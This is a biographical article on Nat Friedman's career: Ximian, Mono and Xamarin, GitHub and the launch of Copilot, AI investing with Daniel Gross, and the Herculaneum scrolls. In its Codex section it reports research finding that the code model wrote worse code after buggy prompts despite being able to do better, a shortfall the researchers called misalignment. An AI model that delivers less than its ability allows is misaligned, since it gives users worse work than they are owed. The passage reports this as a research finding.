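# Nat Friedman: his career from Ximian and Xamarin to GitHub and Meta Superintelligence Labs

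## Linux desktops and mobile apps: Ximian, Novell and Xamarin, 1996–2018

Nat Friedman is an American software founder, executive and investor. He ran GitHub, a site where millions of programmers store and share code, when it released its AI coding assistant Copilot in 2021. He then invested in AI start-ups, and in 2025 he joined Meta to lead its AI products and applied research. Before working on AI, he spent nearly twenty years making tools for other programmers. Most of that work involved or was closely related to open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence.

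As a first-year student at MIT in 1996, Friedman ran LinuxNet, a chat network he had created for people interested in the free operating system Linux. There he got to know Miguel de Icaza, a programmer at the national university in Mexico City. They first met in person at Microsoft in the summer of 1997. Friedman was working on the company's web server, according to Webster (2001) in *LinuxWorld*, and de Icaza had come to interview for a job on the Internet Explorer browser. De Icaza recalled in the Changelog podcast *The History of GNOME, Mono, and Xamarin* that he used the job interview to urge Microsoft to make the browser open source. He went home to Mexico, and Friedman graduated in 1999 in computer science and mathematics.

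In August 1997 de Icaza started GNOME, a project to give Linux a graphical desktop with windows, icons and menus. According to his own history, *The Story of the GNOME project*, he and a student, Federico Mena, sent out the announcement and wrote the first libraries. Friedman appears in that history the following year, at a Linux conference, working on a feature for terminal programs that GNOME later adopted. Press accounts, such as InternetNews' *Nat Friedman Leaves Novell*, sometimes credit him with helping to create GNOME. He did co-found and chair the GNOME Foundation, through which companies backed the project. Its founders announced it in August 2000, but the biography below Friedman's own *A Xamarin + Microsoft Future* (2016) dates it to 1997, which may have added to the confusion.

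### Making money from software that anyone may copy

Linux already had a promising desktop, KDE, when de Icaza began. KDE's code was free, but it relied on the Qt toolkit, whose licence at the time did not let users share modified versions. De Icaza recommended KDE in letters to Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, and Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement. Both rejected it because of Qt. They considered a program only as free as the software it needed to run, a principle Stallman later applied to de Icaza's own work.

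Customers can give away copies of an open-source program, so a company that makes one has to earn its money from support, a hosted service or closed-source extras. Friedman and de Icaza tried several of these. De Icaza told the LinuxWorld writer whom Webster quotes that the company was Friedman's idea. They incorporated it in October 1999 and called it Helix Code until January 2001, when they found they could not trademark the name and changed it to Ximian. Friedman was then 23 and had just raised $15 million in venture capital. Neither founder had run anything before. De Icaza (2009) recalls in *10 years of Ximian* that they hired 90% of their staff from among open-source contributors and people they knew from mailing lists and chat channels, and made "every possible management mistake in the book".

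Their first product was a tested, ready-to-install edition of GNOME with about 80 applications. ESJ's *Linux Start-Up Poised With Desktop Environment* (2000) reported that users could download it and other developers could reuse its code for free. The second was Evolution, which combined mail, calendar and contacts like Microsoft Outlook. According to Webster (2000) in *LinuxPlanet*, the founders planned in September 2000 to make money by selling online services to the software's users.

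Distribution deals did not fill the gap. In bitdrift's podcast interview *Miguel de Icaza* (2026), de Icaza said that Ximian asked Red Hat to pay for its open-source product, and Red Hat answered that Ximian should pay Red Hat to distribute it. Ximian then kept Evolution open but sold a closed plug-in that connected it to Exchange, the Microsoft mail server that many companies ran. De Icaza described the choice as "fire all your friends, or sacrifice your ideals", and said that Stallman removed him from the board of the Free Software Foundation over the plug-in. He still doubts that a company can live on open source alone. Ximian also sold support and services, but what the two men did next followed the plug-in's model of selling a paid product on top of an open core.

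Friedman served as chief executive until 2001, when Ximian brought in David Patrick for the job and Friedman took charge of product management.

### Novell, 2003–2010

Novell, which made networking software for businesses, bought Ximian in August 2003 to strengthen its Linux business. Friedman stayed for more than six years and became Novell's chief technology and strategy officer for open source. In 2005 he launched Hula, an open-source project that began with parts of Novell's commercial mail server, NetMail. During his time there, Novell set out to move 6,000 employees from Windows to SUSE Linux, the version of Linux it sold, and from Microsoft Office to the free OpenOffice.

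His last project at Novell was SUSE Studio, which let users assemble a Linux system for a particular job in a few steps and get back a finished image, a complete copy of the system ready to run. Normally, they would have to install Linux and then add and configure the programs one by one. Linux Pro Magazine's *Ximian Founder Nat Friedman Leaves Novell* (2010) reported his departure on 8 January 2010 and his plan to travel round the world and then found another start-up.

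### How one C# codebase ran on two kinds of phone

That start-up would grow out of Mono, which de Icaza's team had begun at Ximian. The programmers had written Evolution in C, which was fast but which they found hard to work in. Easier languages were too slow on the computers of the time. De Icaza has said that one of them, Guile, took four or five seconds to start, though in another account he said thirteen. In 2000 Microsoft announced .NET, a programming system whose main language, C#, was both easy to use and fast, but it did not run on Linux. De Icaza (2003) told the project's mailing list that he began experimenting when the technical documents appeared in December 2000. In July 2001 Ximian launched Mono, an open-source version of .NET written from Microsoft's published specifications.

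Mono's compiler turns C# into an intermediate code that isn't tied to any particular processor. A second program, the runtime, then translates that code into instructions for the machine it is on. Existing C# code can therefore run on a new system once someone writes a runtime for it. Mono's runtime ordinarily did this translation while the program was running, which is called just-in-time compiling.

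That method doesn't work on Apple's iPhone, because the operating system blocks apps from generating new machine code while running, as a security measure. This was a serious problem for Unity, then a firm of four or five people whose game engine depended on Mono, and Unity asked the Mono team for a way round it. De Icaza at first thought this was "kind of impossible". His colleague Zoltán Varga led the work on a compiler that translated all the code on the developer's computer, so that the phone received finished machine code. A year later, Unity had about 80 employees. The Mono team saw that developers of ordinary apps might want the same thing, and built MonoTouch for the iPhone and Mono for Android. Android allows just-in-time compiling, so Android apps could include the Mono runtime and translate their code on the phone.

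Mono's tools let a company write the inner workings of an app once for Android, iPhone and Windows, instead of writing the whole app three times in Java, Objective-C and C#. In a banking app, for example, the same C# code could check a transfer, store the account history and communicate with the bank's server on every phone. The tools also included bindings, which are C# names for each phone's own functions, so a request for a button in C# produced a real Apple button on an iPhone and a real Android button on an Android phone. The app therefore looked and behaved like other apps on the phone, but the developer still had to design the screens separately for each system. De Icaza recommended this split between shared logic and separate presentation in *Xamarin recruits best CEO in the Industry* (2011) and the post before it. Xamarin.Forms (2014) later let developers describe many screens once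 as well, using a common set of controls that the software matched to each system's own.

Even with shared code, Android was harder to support than the iPhone because it ran on many devices with different processors and faulty drivers. De Icaza told bitdrift that this variety caused about 90% of the failures customers reported on Android. His Android team had to be much larger than his iPhone team. The company eventually set up a lab of real phones where customers could test their apps, and a set of tests that ran cleanly on iPhones might pass on about 5% of the Android models.

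### The patent dispute over Mono

Many Linux users rejected Mono because Microsoft held patents on the technology it copied. Linux Magazine's *Miguel de Icaza and his ostracization from FOSS* counted 97 anti-Mono posts and articles on a single day in 2007. An agreement between Novell and Microsoft had made users more suspicious.

Stallman (2009) made the most careful case against relying on Mono in *Why free software shouldn't depend on Mono or C#*. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, had decided to include Mono in its default GNOME installation because the note-taking program Tomboy needed it. Stallman thought Microsoft was probably planning to use its patents one day to drive free versions of C# underground, and that every program written in C# would then be lost too. He did not object to Mono itself, since it let people run their existing C# programs on a free system. But he wanted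 programmers to stop writing new ones and Linux distributions to stop installing Mono by default.

The free-software developer Richard Dale (2009), in *Should Qt and KDE apps written in C# be considered Free Software?*, found this position incoherent, asking how a free C# could be good if writing programs in it was a mistake. That charge seems too strong, since one can welcome a way to run old programs and still advise against writing new ones that depend on it. A better objection is that Stallman gave no evidence that Microsoft intended to sue. But de Icaza has since said that Microsoft hinted for years that it might, so the worry had some basis.

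Microsoft never brought the feared patent lawsuit over Mono. In March 2016 it issued a broad promise covering its patents as they applied to Mono, and put the code under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use. This resolved the practical objection seven years after Stallman raised it. That does not mean Stallman was wrong to worry in 2009, when the outcome depended on Microsoft's goodwill and the company had shown little of it.

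People outside the Linux world did not care, which mattered more to the business. Game makers and phone developers wanted a tool that worked, and they were willing to pay for it.

### Xamarin, 2011–2016

In April 2011 the software group Attachmate completed its purchase of Novell. De Icaza's team had been trying for more than a year to turn Mono into an independent company. On 2 May, Attachmate laid off the Mono staff in the United States and Canada, and a few days later it laid off those in Europe, Brazil and Japan. De Icaza announced Xamarin on 16 May, and Friedman joined that month as a founder and chief executive. Friedman has since named a third co-founder, Joseph Hill.

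De Icaza mentioned outside investors in his first announcement, but the founders funded the company's start themselves. They also had a legal difficulty, because they meant to sell replacements for MonoTouch and Mono for Android, which they had written for Novell and Attachmate now owned. That July Novell, by then an Attachmate subsidiary, granted Xamarin a perpetual licence to both products and to Mono.

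Mono already ran on servers and inside games, but Friedman told Xconomy's *Xamarin Beckons Windows Developers to Build iOS and Android Apps* that he and de Icaza decided early on to be a mobile company and use Mono to do it. That made the huge number of people who already wrote C# for Windows potential customers. Xamarin sold them subscriptions and kept Mono open source. It raised $12 million in 2012, which Friedman said it did not strictly need, then $16 million in 2013 and $54 million in 2014. Friedman wrote that by February 2016 it had more than 350 staff, thousands of customers and tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. These are the company's own round figures, and he did not give one for profit.

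Microsoft was the obvious buyer for Xamarin. An investor had arranged for the founders to meet Satya Nadella while he still ran Microsoft's cloud business, and the two companies were working together before he became chief executive in 2014. Fortune (2016) reported that rumours of a purchase had also circulated in 2014, but Microsoft settled for a wider partnership then. It announced the acquisition on 24 February 2016 and completed it on 18 March. Neither company has disclosed the price, and the figures in circulation come from a Wall Street Journal report of between $400 million and $500 million.

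Two weeks after the deal closed, Friedman announced in Microsoft's *Xamarin for Everyone* (2016) that every edition of Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, would include Xamarin at no extra cost. Microsoft gave Mono to the .NET Foundation, including improvements for phones that Xamarin had kept closed, and promised to open-source the Xamarin development kits for Android, iPhone and Mac under the MIT licence. Xamarin had little to sell besides this closed code, but Microsoft had many other products, and a free Xamarin gave programmers one more reason to stay with C# and Visual Studio.

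In May 2022 Microsoft released .NET MAUI, a successor to Xamarin.Forms, and it ended support for Xamarin on 1 May 2024. That August it handed Mono to WineHQ, the organisation behind Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux. De Icaza had written some of his earliest open-source code for Wine in the early 1990s.

Friedman became a corporate vice president at Microsoft, in charge of its mobile developer tools. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had not expected to stay much beyond a year, but that the quality of Nadella's leadership team changed his mind. He was still there in June 2018, when Microsoft announced that it was buying GitHub and that he would run it.

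## Running GitHub and launching Copilot, 2018–2021

Most programmers who share a project use Git, a free program that stores every saved version of the code and records who changed what. GitHub, founded in 2008, hosts these records, called repositories, on the web. A programmer who wants to fix a bug in someone else's project copies the repository, changes the copy and sends the owner a pull request, which shows the changes line by line. The owner can ask for corrections and then merge the new code into the project. Users report bugs and request features on the same site. By 2018 much of the open-source world worked this way.

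### The purchase and the distrust

Friedman told Patel that he suggested buying GitHub in his first week at Microsoft, in spring 2016, and that Nadella wasn't sure Microsoft could get away with it. He later argued in a memo that developers had begun to choose the software their companies bought, as IT departments used to do. A generation of developers had no attachment to Microsoft, he wrote, and the largest group of them was on GitHub. If Microsoft ran the site even competently, they might consider its other products. Nadella replied within minutes and, at a meeting afterward, asked whether $2 billion would be enough. Microsoft eventually paid $7.5 billion. Friedman remembers writing the memo about a year after he arrived and signing a deal three weeks after the meeting. Those dates can't both be right, since Microsoft announced the purchase in June 2018.

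The news leaked on a Friday, and developers spent the weekend urging each other to leave. Many remembered the patent fears over Mono and the time Microsoft's previous chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux a cancer. Microsoft also had a clear conflict of interest, because GitHub held its competitors' code and Microsoft could use the site to push its own cloud service and programming tools. GitLab, a rival host, reported ten times its usual daily number of incoming projects.

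Friedman thinks his open-source background helped a little, because a few people who read that someone from open source would run GitHub decided to wait some months before moving off it. When the deal closed in October 2018, he repeated two promises from June in a post titled *Pull request successfully merged. Starting build…*. GitHub would operate independently and support developers in their choice of "any language, license, tool, platform, or cloud", and it would keep its approach to product design. He started as chief executive on 29 October.

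Microsoft also made a concession on patents. GitHub had already pledged its patents to open source, so Microsoft had to cancel that pledge or join it. Friedman told Patel that Microsoft pledged its whole portfolio, which he found poetic after his years on the other side of the argument. Microsoft made the commitment that October by joining the Open Invention Network, whose members license their patents to one another only for use in Linux and related software.

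Microsoft kept its promise of independence to GitHub for almost seven years. In August 2025 Friedman's successor resigned, and Microsoft moved GitHub into its AI division without appointing another chief executive.

### A company with stage fright

At a conference held by the payments company Stripe in April 2026, Friedman described how he ran GitHub. He could not intervene in the company while regulators in Brussels and Washington reviewed the purchase, so he spent a couple of months talking to its customers. According to Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, they told him they wanted more of their work to happen inside GitHub. For example, programmers had to connect an outside service for continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests a program each time someone changes it.

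When Friedman arrived, he found that the staff had "stage fright". Many of the people who designed GitHub had left, and their successors hesitated to release anything that was not perfect because they were afraid of spoiling something users loved. On his first morning he showed the heads of engineering and product a list of complaints that users had been collecting and voting on for years, because GitHub had no public feedback channel of its own. He asked them to choose one and release a fix by the end of the day. They then did the same every day for 100 days.

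The fixes were small, but they showed users that GitHub was working for them, not Microsoft. Friedman also learned which teams were good and which parts of the code were in poor shape, faster than he would have from a six-month project. He admits that nobody knows whether the exercise made a big difference.

Friedman told the Stripe audience that if he could judge a team's health by only one number, it would be the time the team takes to go from an idea to a release, to users' reactions, and to a better idea. For a new product whose value is uncertain, he likes to get that time down to a day, though he accepts that some things, such as a database, may need to change more slowly. He also ignores the organisation chart and works directly with whoever is doing the work, which he called "probably toxic in some ways". A former colleague told Patel that many of GitHub's design decisions came from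 Friedman. Friedman replied that others at the company probably thought this was terrible, and that it does not scale. But he feared that someone with excellent judgement was being worn down by consensus, and he preferred a mix of excellent results and outright failures to a steady average.

This is Friedman's account of his own success, so GitHub's releases are better evidence. In January 2019 GitHub made private repositories free for small groups. That year it also introduced Sponsors, through which users pay open-source developers. It bought Dependabot, which finds outdated and vulnerable components, and Semmle, whose software searches code for security flaws, and built both into its security tools. In 2020 it released the full version of its mobile app and bought npm, which distributes most of the packages that JavaScript programmers use. It also launched Codespaces that year, a complete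 programming setup that runs in a browser.

GitHub announced Actions, the tool that filled the gap in automated testing, at its conference in October 2018, shortly before Friedman took over (Changelog, *GitHub Actions is the next big thing*). The idea was not his, but under him GitHub added continuous integration and released Actions to everyone in November 2019.

GitHub had 31 million developers when Friedman started and reported 73 million in November 2021, an increase of about 33% a year. The analyst firm RedMonk noted that GitHub had already grown 35% in 2018, from 23 million to 31 million. Keeping growth at about the same rate was a real achievement given the threats to leave, but the figures don't show that Friedman's method sped it up.

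### Immigration enforcement, takedowns and sanctions

In October 2019 GitHub employees objected when the company renewed a software licence for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants. In a message to staff that GitHub also published, Friedman wrote that he opposed the government's separation of migrant families, but that the sale had brought in less than $200,000 and GitHub could not see what ICE did with the software. He compared GitHub's position to that of Microsoft, which does not ask what customers write in Word. GitHub kept the contract and promised $500,000 to charities that help immigrants. Employees replied in an open letter that a donation could not offset the harm, and several resigned. The comparison with Word explains why GitHub should not inspect its customers' work, but does not address the employees' point that they already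 knew what ICE did.

A year later the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, claiming that it bypassed copy protection. GitHub took it down on 23 October 2020. Friedman then joined the project's chat channel and offered to help its developers get it back. After the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in a letter that the program did not bypass copy protection, GitHub restored it on 16 November. It promised to have lawyers and engineers examine such claims before removing anything, and set aside $1 million to help developers defend themselves.

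Because of US sanctions, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019, which shut some programmers out of their private repositories without warning. Friedman said that the law required this, that GitHub was keeping public repositories open, and that it took no pleasure in the restrictions. GitHub spent about two years persuading the US Treasury to grant it a licence for Iran, and restored full service there in January 2021. It did not yet have licences for Syria or Crimea.

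### From chatbot to grey text

Copilot began with GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI released in mid-2020. Language models are trained to predict text, including code, and can then generate it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Friedman contacted OpenAI's leaders, who were already trying their models on code, and both sides agreed to build something together without knowing what it would be.

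The first prototype was a chatbot that answered programming questions. Friedman recalls that about a quarter of its answers were superb and the rest useless. The team then tried generating whole functions, which are named blocks of code that do one job. The programmer had to press a key, wait and read several versions, and often none worked. Suggesting single lines from a drop-down menu was better, but it meant giving up longer suggestions.

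Alex Graveley, an engineer who had worked with Friedman at Ximian, found a way to decide how much code Copilot should suggest. The editor detects from a program's structure whether the cursor is at the start of a block. If it is, Copilot suggests the whole block, and otherwise it only completes the line. The suggestion appears in grey where the code would go, as Gmail does with sentences, and the programmer accepts it with one key or keeps typing. The team also needed a model small enough to respond quickly but large enough to be accurate. After four or five months of this work, more than 60% of the people who installed Copilot were still using it 30 days later. They were GitHub's own engineers, who may have been unusually patient with it, but they could easily have switched it off if it kept interrupting them.

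Patrick Collison of Stripe introduced Friedman as Copilot's architect. Friedman says he started the project and pushed it, but he credits Graveley with the idea that made it usable. Collison also dated the launch to 2020, and Friedman first agreed, then said he was not sure. Work began in 2020, and Friedman announced the preview on 29 June 2021 in a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where he said GitHub had been building it with OpenAI "for the last year" (quoted in Visual Studio Magazine, 2021).

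### How the model writes code

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. In training, it receives some existing code and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows more likely next time. After billions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, common functions and how comments relate to the code below them.

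Suppose a programmer types a comment asking for the number of days between two dates, then the first line of a function. Copilot's editor extension sends this text to a server, along with other code from the file. The model computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. The extension then displays the result. The first Copilot relied mostly on the code before the cursor, and later versions also used the code after it. Copilot did not run the program at any stage to check whether the suggestion worked.

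OpenAI called its code model Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe a research version related to the one in Copilot. In May 2020, they collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which they filtered down to 159 gigabytes. They then continued training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on this code. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English did not improve the final result, but it made training faster.

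To test Codex, OpenAI's researchers wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem gave the model a function's first line and a description of its purpose, and the model had to write the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 7.7 per problem. Earlier studies had often measured how closely the output resembled a reference answer, but that doesn't reliably show whether a program works.

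The score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The researchers generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random all fail. If 20 of the 200 answers are correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

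Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-3 solved none, and the free version of Tabnine, a leading code-completion product of the time, solved 2.6%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. That higher figure is a poor guide to Copilot's performance, because it assumes tests are available to pick out the right answer, and a programmer in the middle of a line has none. When Chen and colleagues trained the model further on correct standalone functions, it solved 37.7% at the first attempt. Generating 100 answers and choosing the one with the highest average probability per token raised this to 44.5%.

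Codex struggled when the researchers chained simple instructions, such as putting a text in lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. It also wrote worse code when the code before it contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt told it to write correctly. The researchers classed this as misalignment because the model was able to write better code but didn't. It had learned to continue text in the same style, and buggy code tends to be followed by more bugs. The difference in quality between code written after buggy examples and after clean ones grew with the size of the model, so the researchers expected the problem to get worse.

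As of late 2026, coding models work as AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They edit several files, run the tests and correct their own errors, and they often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Friedman saw this direction early. In 2023 he told Patel that Copilot already wrote more than half of its users' code, up from a little over 20% at launch, and that he saw no reason it would not reach 95%. GitHub had put the figure at 46% a month earlier.

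### Who owns the suggestions?

Most open-source licences set conditions on reuse, commonly that every copy must carry the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub trained Copilot on such code, but its suggestions left the notices out, and many programmers thought GitHub was selling their work back to them without credit.

Friedman replied on Hacker News on launch day that training AI on public data is fair use, meaning that US copyright law allows it without permission, and that "the output belongs to the operator, just like with a compiler". The comparison works when the model writes new code but not when it repeats someone else's, because a compiler starts from the programmer's own code. Compilers sometimes insert code of their own, though, and the makers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, had to add an exception to their licence so that users could distribute the compiled programs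 on their own terms.

Chen and colleagues cite a GitHub study in which fewer than 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions matched the training data, and say that the matches were expressions common to many programs. Within days of the launch, though, users got Copilot to reproduce a famous passage of code from the video game Quake III, including its comments. Programmers have pasted that passage into many projects, which probably explains why the model had memorised it. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 matches for every million suggestions.

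A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of their claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reports that he later dismissed the main remaining copyright claim but let the programmers keep arguing that the companies had broken the terms of open-source licences.

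That copyright claim rested on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing an author's name or notice from a work. On 16 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm, but held that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, and so does not "remove or alter" notices from a copy of the programmers' work. EFF had filed a brief supporting the companies, and Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling on its behalf in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The programmers also had a theory about what happened to the notices when the companies used code for training. The court refused to consider it because they had not given proper notice that they meant to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win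 Over Source Code Suit*.

Two claims for breach of contract survive, but the companies have mostly won so far, without a ruling on either point Friedman made in 2021. By the time of the appeal, the programmers had no claim for ordinary copyright infringement, where a fair-use defence usually arises, and the judges did not decide who owns Copilot's output.

### Leaving GitHub

Friedman announced on 3 November 2021 that he was stepping down, and Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's head of product, took over on 15 November. Copilot was still a free preview, and GitHub began charging for it the following June. Building it had taken the resources of Microsoft, OpenAI and GitHub, and Friedman told Patel that he was spending too much time coordinating people across the three companies. He still had plans for GitHub and was torn about leaving, but he wanted to work in small teams again.

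## Investing in AI with Daniel Gross and reading the Herculaneum scrolls, 2021–2025

After GitHub, Friedman invested in other people's companies rather than starting another of his own. His partner, Daniel Gross, is from Jerusalem and co-founded the search company Greplin in 2010 as a teenager. Apple bought it in 2013, and Gross worked on machine learning at Apple before joining the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2017 to run its AI track. He and Friedman began making large AI investments together in 2021 and called their firm NFDG, after their initials.

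### More research than products

The two men already ran AI Grant, which they had set up in 2017 to give small sums to people doing basic research. It funded 36 of them, some of whom went on to found companies such as Cohere, which makes language models. By August 2022 they thought, as they wrote on AI Grant's website, that AI research was abundant but work on products was just getting started, and they relaunched the programme to invest in start-ups. Patrick Collison recalled at the Stripe conference that this was a couple of months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

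The website included their guesses about what good AI products would look like. They thought language models alternated between "spooky and kooky", so designers should minimise the inconvenience of a bad answer, as Copilot already did by showing its suggestions in grey text. They also warned that large models are slow and that slow mistakes are annoying. They wanted to see Copilots for lawyers and sales staff, and a search tool that answered questions with custom articles and citations. Perplexity, one of the first start-ups they chose, became known for this kind of search.

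ChatGPT soon gave them good evidence. Friedman told Patel that people had not known how good GPT-3 was until OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and released it as a chatbot. The website had also argued that start-ups would build the best products, because big companies are bad at inventing them and worry about their reputations. But ChatGPT came from a research lab backed by Microsoft. By March 2023 Friedman was more impressed by the big companies, which had dismissed web apps and the iPhone but were taking AI seriously from the start.

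In June 2024, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, interviewed the pair for the seventh time (Thompson, 2024, *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI*). Friedman still thought products were holding the field back. He said there was a "massive capability overhang", meaning that models could do far more than anyone had yet made useful. He blamed this partly on the first AI founders, who were mostly researchers and wanted to keep doing research.

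One of Friedman's own experiments suggests that the problem was sometimes the model rather than the product. He had built natbot, a small program that used GPT-3 to browse the web and click on things. When he got early access to GPT-4, he plugged it in and expected a big improvement, but natbot got only slightly better. He concluded that GPT-4's training data contained too few examples of people using websites, which a better interface could not have fixed.

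### What a start-up got from AI Grant

Anyone could apply, with or without credentials or a company, but winners had to form a Delaware company before they got the money. Friedman and Gross looked for people with a useful idea and preferably a working demonstration. They put in $10 million of their own money, enough for 40 investments of $250,000 each.

They invested through a SAFE, a contract in which the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some at an agreed price. Most SAFEs cap the valuation used to calculate the investor's share, but AI Grant's did not. If a start-up's next investors valued it at $25 million, AI Grant would own about 1% of it, whereas a $10 million cap would have given it about 2.5%. AI Grant could, however, claim any better terms that the start-up offered to later SAFE investors.

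Founders also received credits for free services. The largest was $350,000 for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Microsoft confirmed in 2023. OpenAI, Cohere and AssemblyAI each gave $50,000, and founders got $1,000 for nat.dev, a site Friedman launched in 2023 where users could try language models from several companies. In total, the credits were worth more than twice the cash. AI Grant separately offered open-source projects between $10,000 and $100,000 without taking shares in return.

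These terms were generous, but besides a small stake, Friedman and Gross probably gained an early look at promising companies through AI Grant, which was useful because they also made their own investments of between $1 million and $100 million. The first group had 26 start-ups, including Perplexity and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Later groups included Pika, a video company, and Granola, which makes an AI notepad for meetings.

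### Renting chips from an investor

Many of these companies needed graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but GPUs were scarce in 2023. Large cloud companies wanted multi-year contracts. Smaller providers were more flexible but sometimes made start-ups wait while they served larger customers.

A start-up often needs a lot of chips for a short time. It might train a video model on 1,000 GPUs for three weeks, then need hardly any for two months while it studies the results. NFDG set up the Andromeda Cluster to meet this need, reserving a large number of chips in advance and renting them to its companies as they needed them. One company could train while another studied its results, so the chips stayed busy and no company had to pay for them all year.

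The cluster opened in June 2023 with 2,512 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to its owners. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* cites a Forbes report that NFDG committed more than $100 million upfront, and puts the cluster at more than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024. Andromeda leased its chips from CoreWeave and other providers, which spared it the risk of owning hardware that loses value quickly, and charged slightly more than it paid.

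It soon ran out of capacity, and its staff began calling telecoms companies, cryptocurrency miners and computer makers to ask for spare chips. In November 2023 Gross hired Wil Moushey, whose own start-up had just closed, to run what had become a trading desk. Moushey says that chips were still available, contrary to common belief, but were scattered among many owners, and somebody had to find them, test them and make them work in the same way.

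The cluster also helped NFDG compete for investments, because a founder with several offers had a reason to choose the investor who could also supply GPUs. This gave Friedman and Gross leverage over companies that depended on them for both money and GPUs. Andromeda later became a separate company, and Upstarts Media reports that NFDG's companies now get no special treatment from it. Its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that the investment firm Paradigm had put in a total of $60 million, and the latest round valued Andromeda at $1.5 billion. Friedman and Gross are no longer actively involved in the company.

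### An offer from OpenAI and the fund's returns

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The technology news site The Information reported that the board then approached Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI and advised AI Grant, about becoming interim chief executive, and that both declined. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Altman returned within days.

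Nolan (2025) reports that Gross founded another company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Daniel Levy. The company said it would build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. NFDG invested, which gave Friedman a financial interest in the company.

Kruppa and Mascarenhas, in *Tokens Are AI Boom’s New Favorite Metric; Quick Payout for Friedman-Gross Fund*, reported that the NFDG fund had raised more than $1 billion in 2023 and that Meta was discussing buying part of it. SaaStr's *The Unlikely Journey of One Of Silicon Valley’s Fastest-Growing Debut Venture Funds*, a second-hand account, puts the amount at $1.1 billion and says the fund's investments quadrupled in value within two years, led by Safe Superintelligence.

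That company's valuation rose from $5 billion to $30 billion. SaaStr dates the higher figure to 2024, but Nolan shows that the company was still raising money at that valuation in February 2025. A stake bought at $5 billion would have been worth about six times as much on paper, but the company had no revenue, and the stake gained value only because new investors were willing to pay more. Much of NFDG's reported success therefore came from a paper gain in a company that one of its two partners had co-founded.

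Friedman and Gross also helped seed Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner to bet on the arrival of human-level AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025, and that it lost 67% in July 2026 but was still up 80% for the year.

### Reading a scroll without opening it

Outside the technology industry, Friedman became best known for a project to read the Herculaneum scrolls, which made no money. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a villa at Herculaneum under about 20 metres of mud and ash. The heat turned the papyrus scrolls in the villa's library to something like charcoal. Workers found them in the 1750s. People destroyed hundreds by cutting them with daggers and pouring mercury between the layers. About 600 are still roughly intact.

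Friedman read about the scrolls during the Covid lockdowns. In 2022 he emailed Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky who was trying to read them with X-rays. Seales thought the emails were spam. Friedman had his assistant call the department's secretary, and the two men eventually agreed to hold a competition, the Vesuvius Challenge, which they launched in March 2023.

Seales had already scanned two of the scrolls at a particle accelerator near Oxford. A scan is a stack of cross-sections in which the rolled papyrus appears as a crumpled spiral. Each cross-section is 8 micrometres thick, so a scroll 10 centimetres tall would produce 12,500 of them. Software or a person traces one layer of the spiral from slice to slice, a step called segmentation. The computer then flattens the traced surface into a sheet. Seales had used this method to read a burnt scroll from En-Gedi,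 near the Dead Sea, and found that it contained part of Leviticus.

The ink in the En-Gedi scroll showed up brightly in the scan. The Herculaneum ink absorbs X-rays about as well as the papyrus does, so the flattened sheet looks blank. To detect the ink, Seales's team used fragments that had broken off during earlier attempts to open the scrolls. Letters on these fragments are visible in infrared photographs. The team scanned the fragments, matched each scan to its photograph and trained a neural network to recognise patterns in the X-ray data that indicate ink.

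Patel asked whether a network trained on fragments would work inside a scroll, where the ink presses against the next layer of papyrus instead of touching air. Friedman agreed this was a real problem. He gave the project about a 50% chance of success that year, and thought Seales's team would manage it in several years without a contest. He preferred a prize to a grant because there were many possible methods, and a crowd would try more of them.

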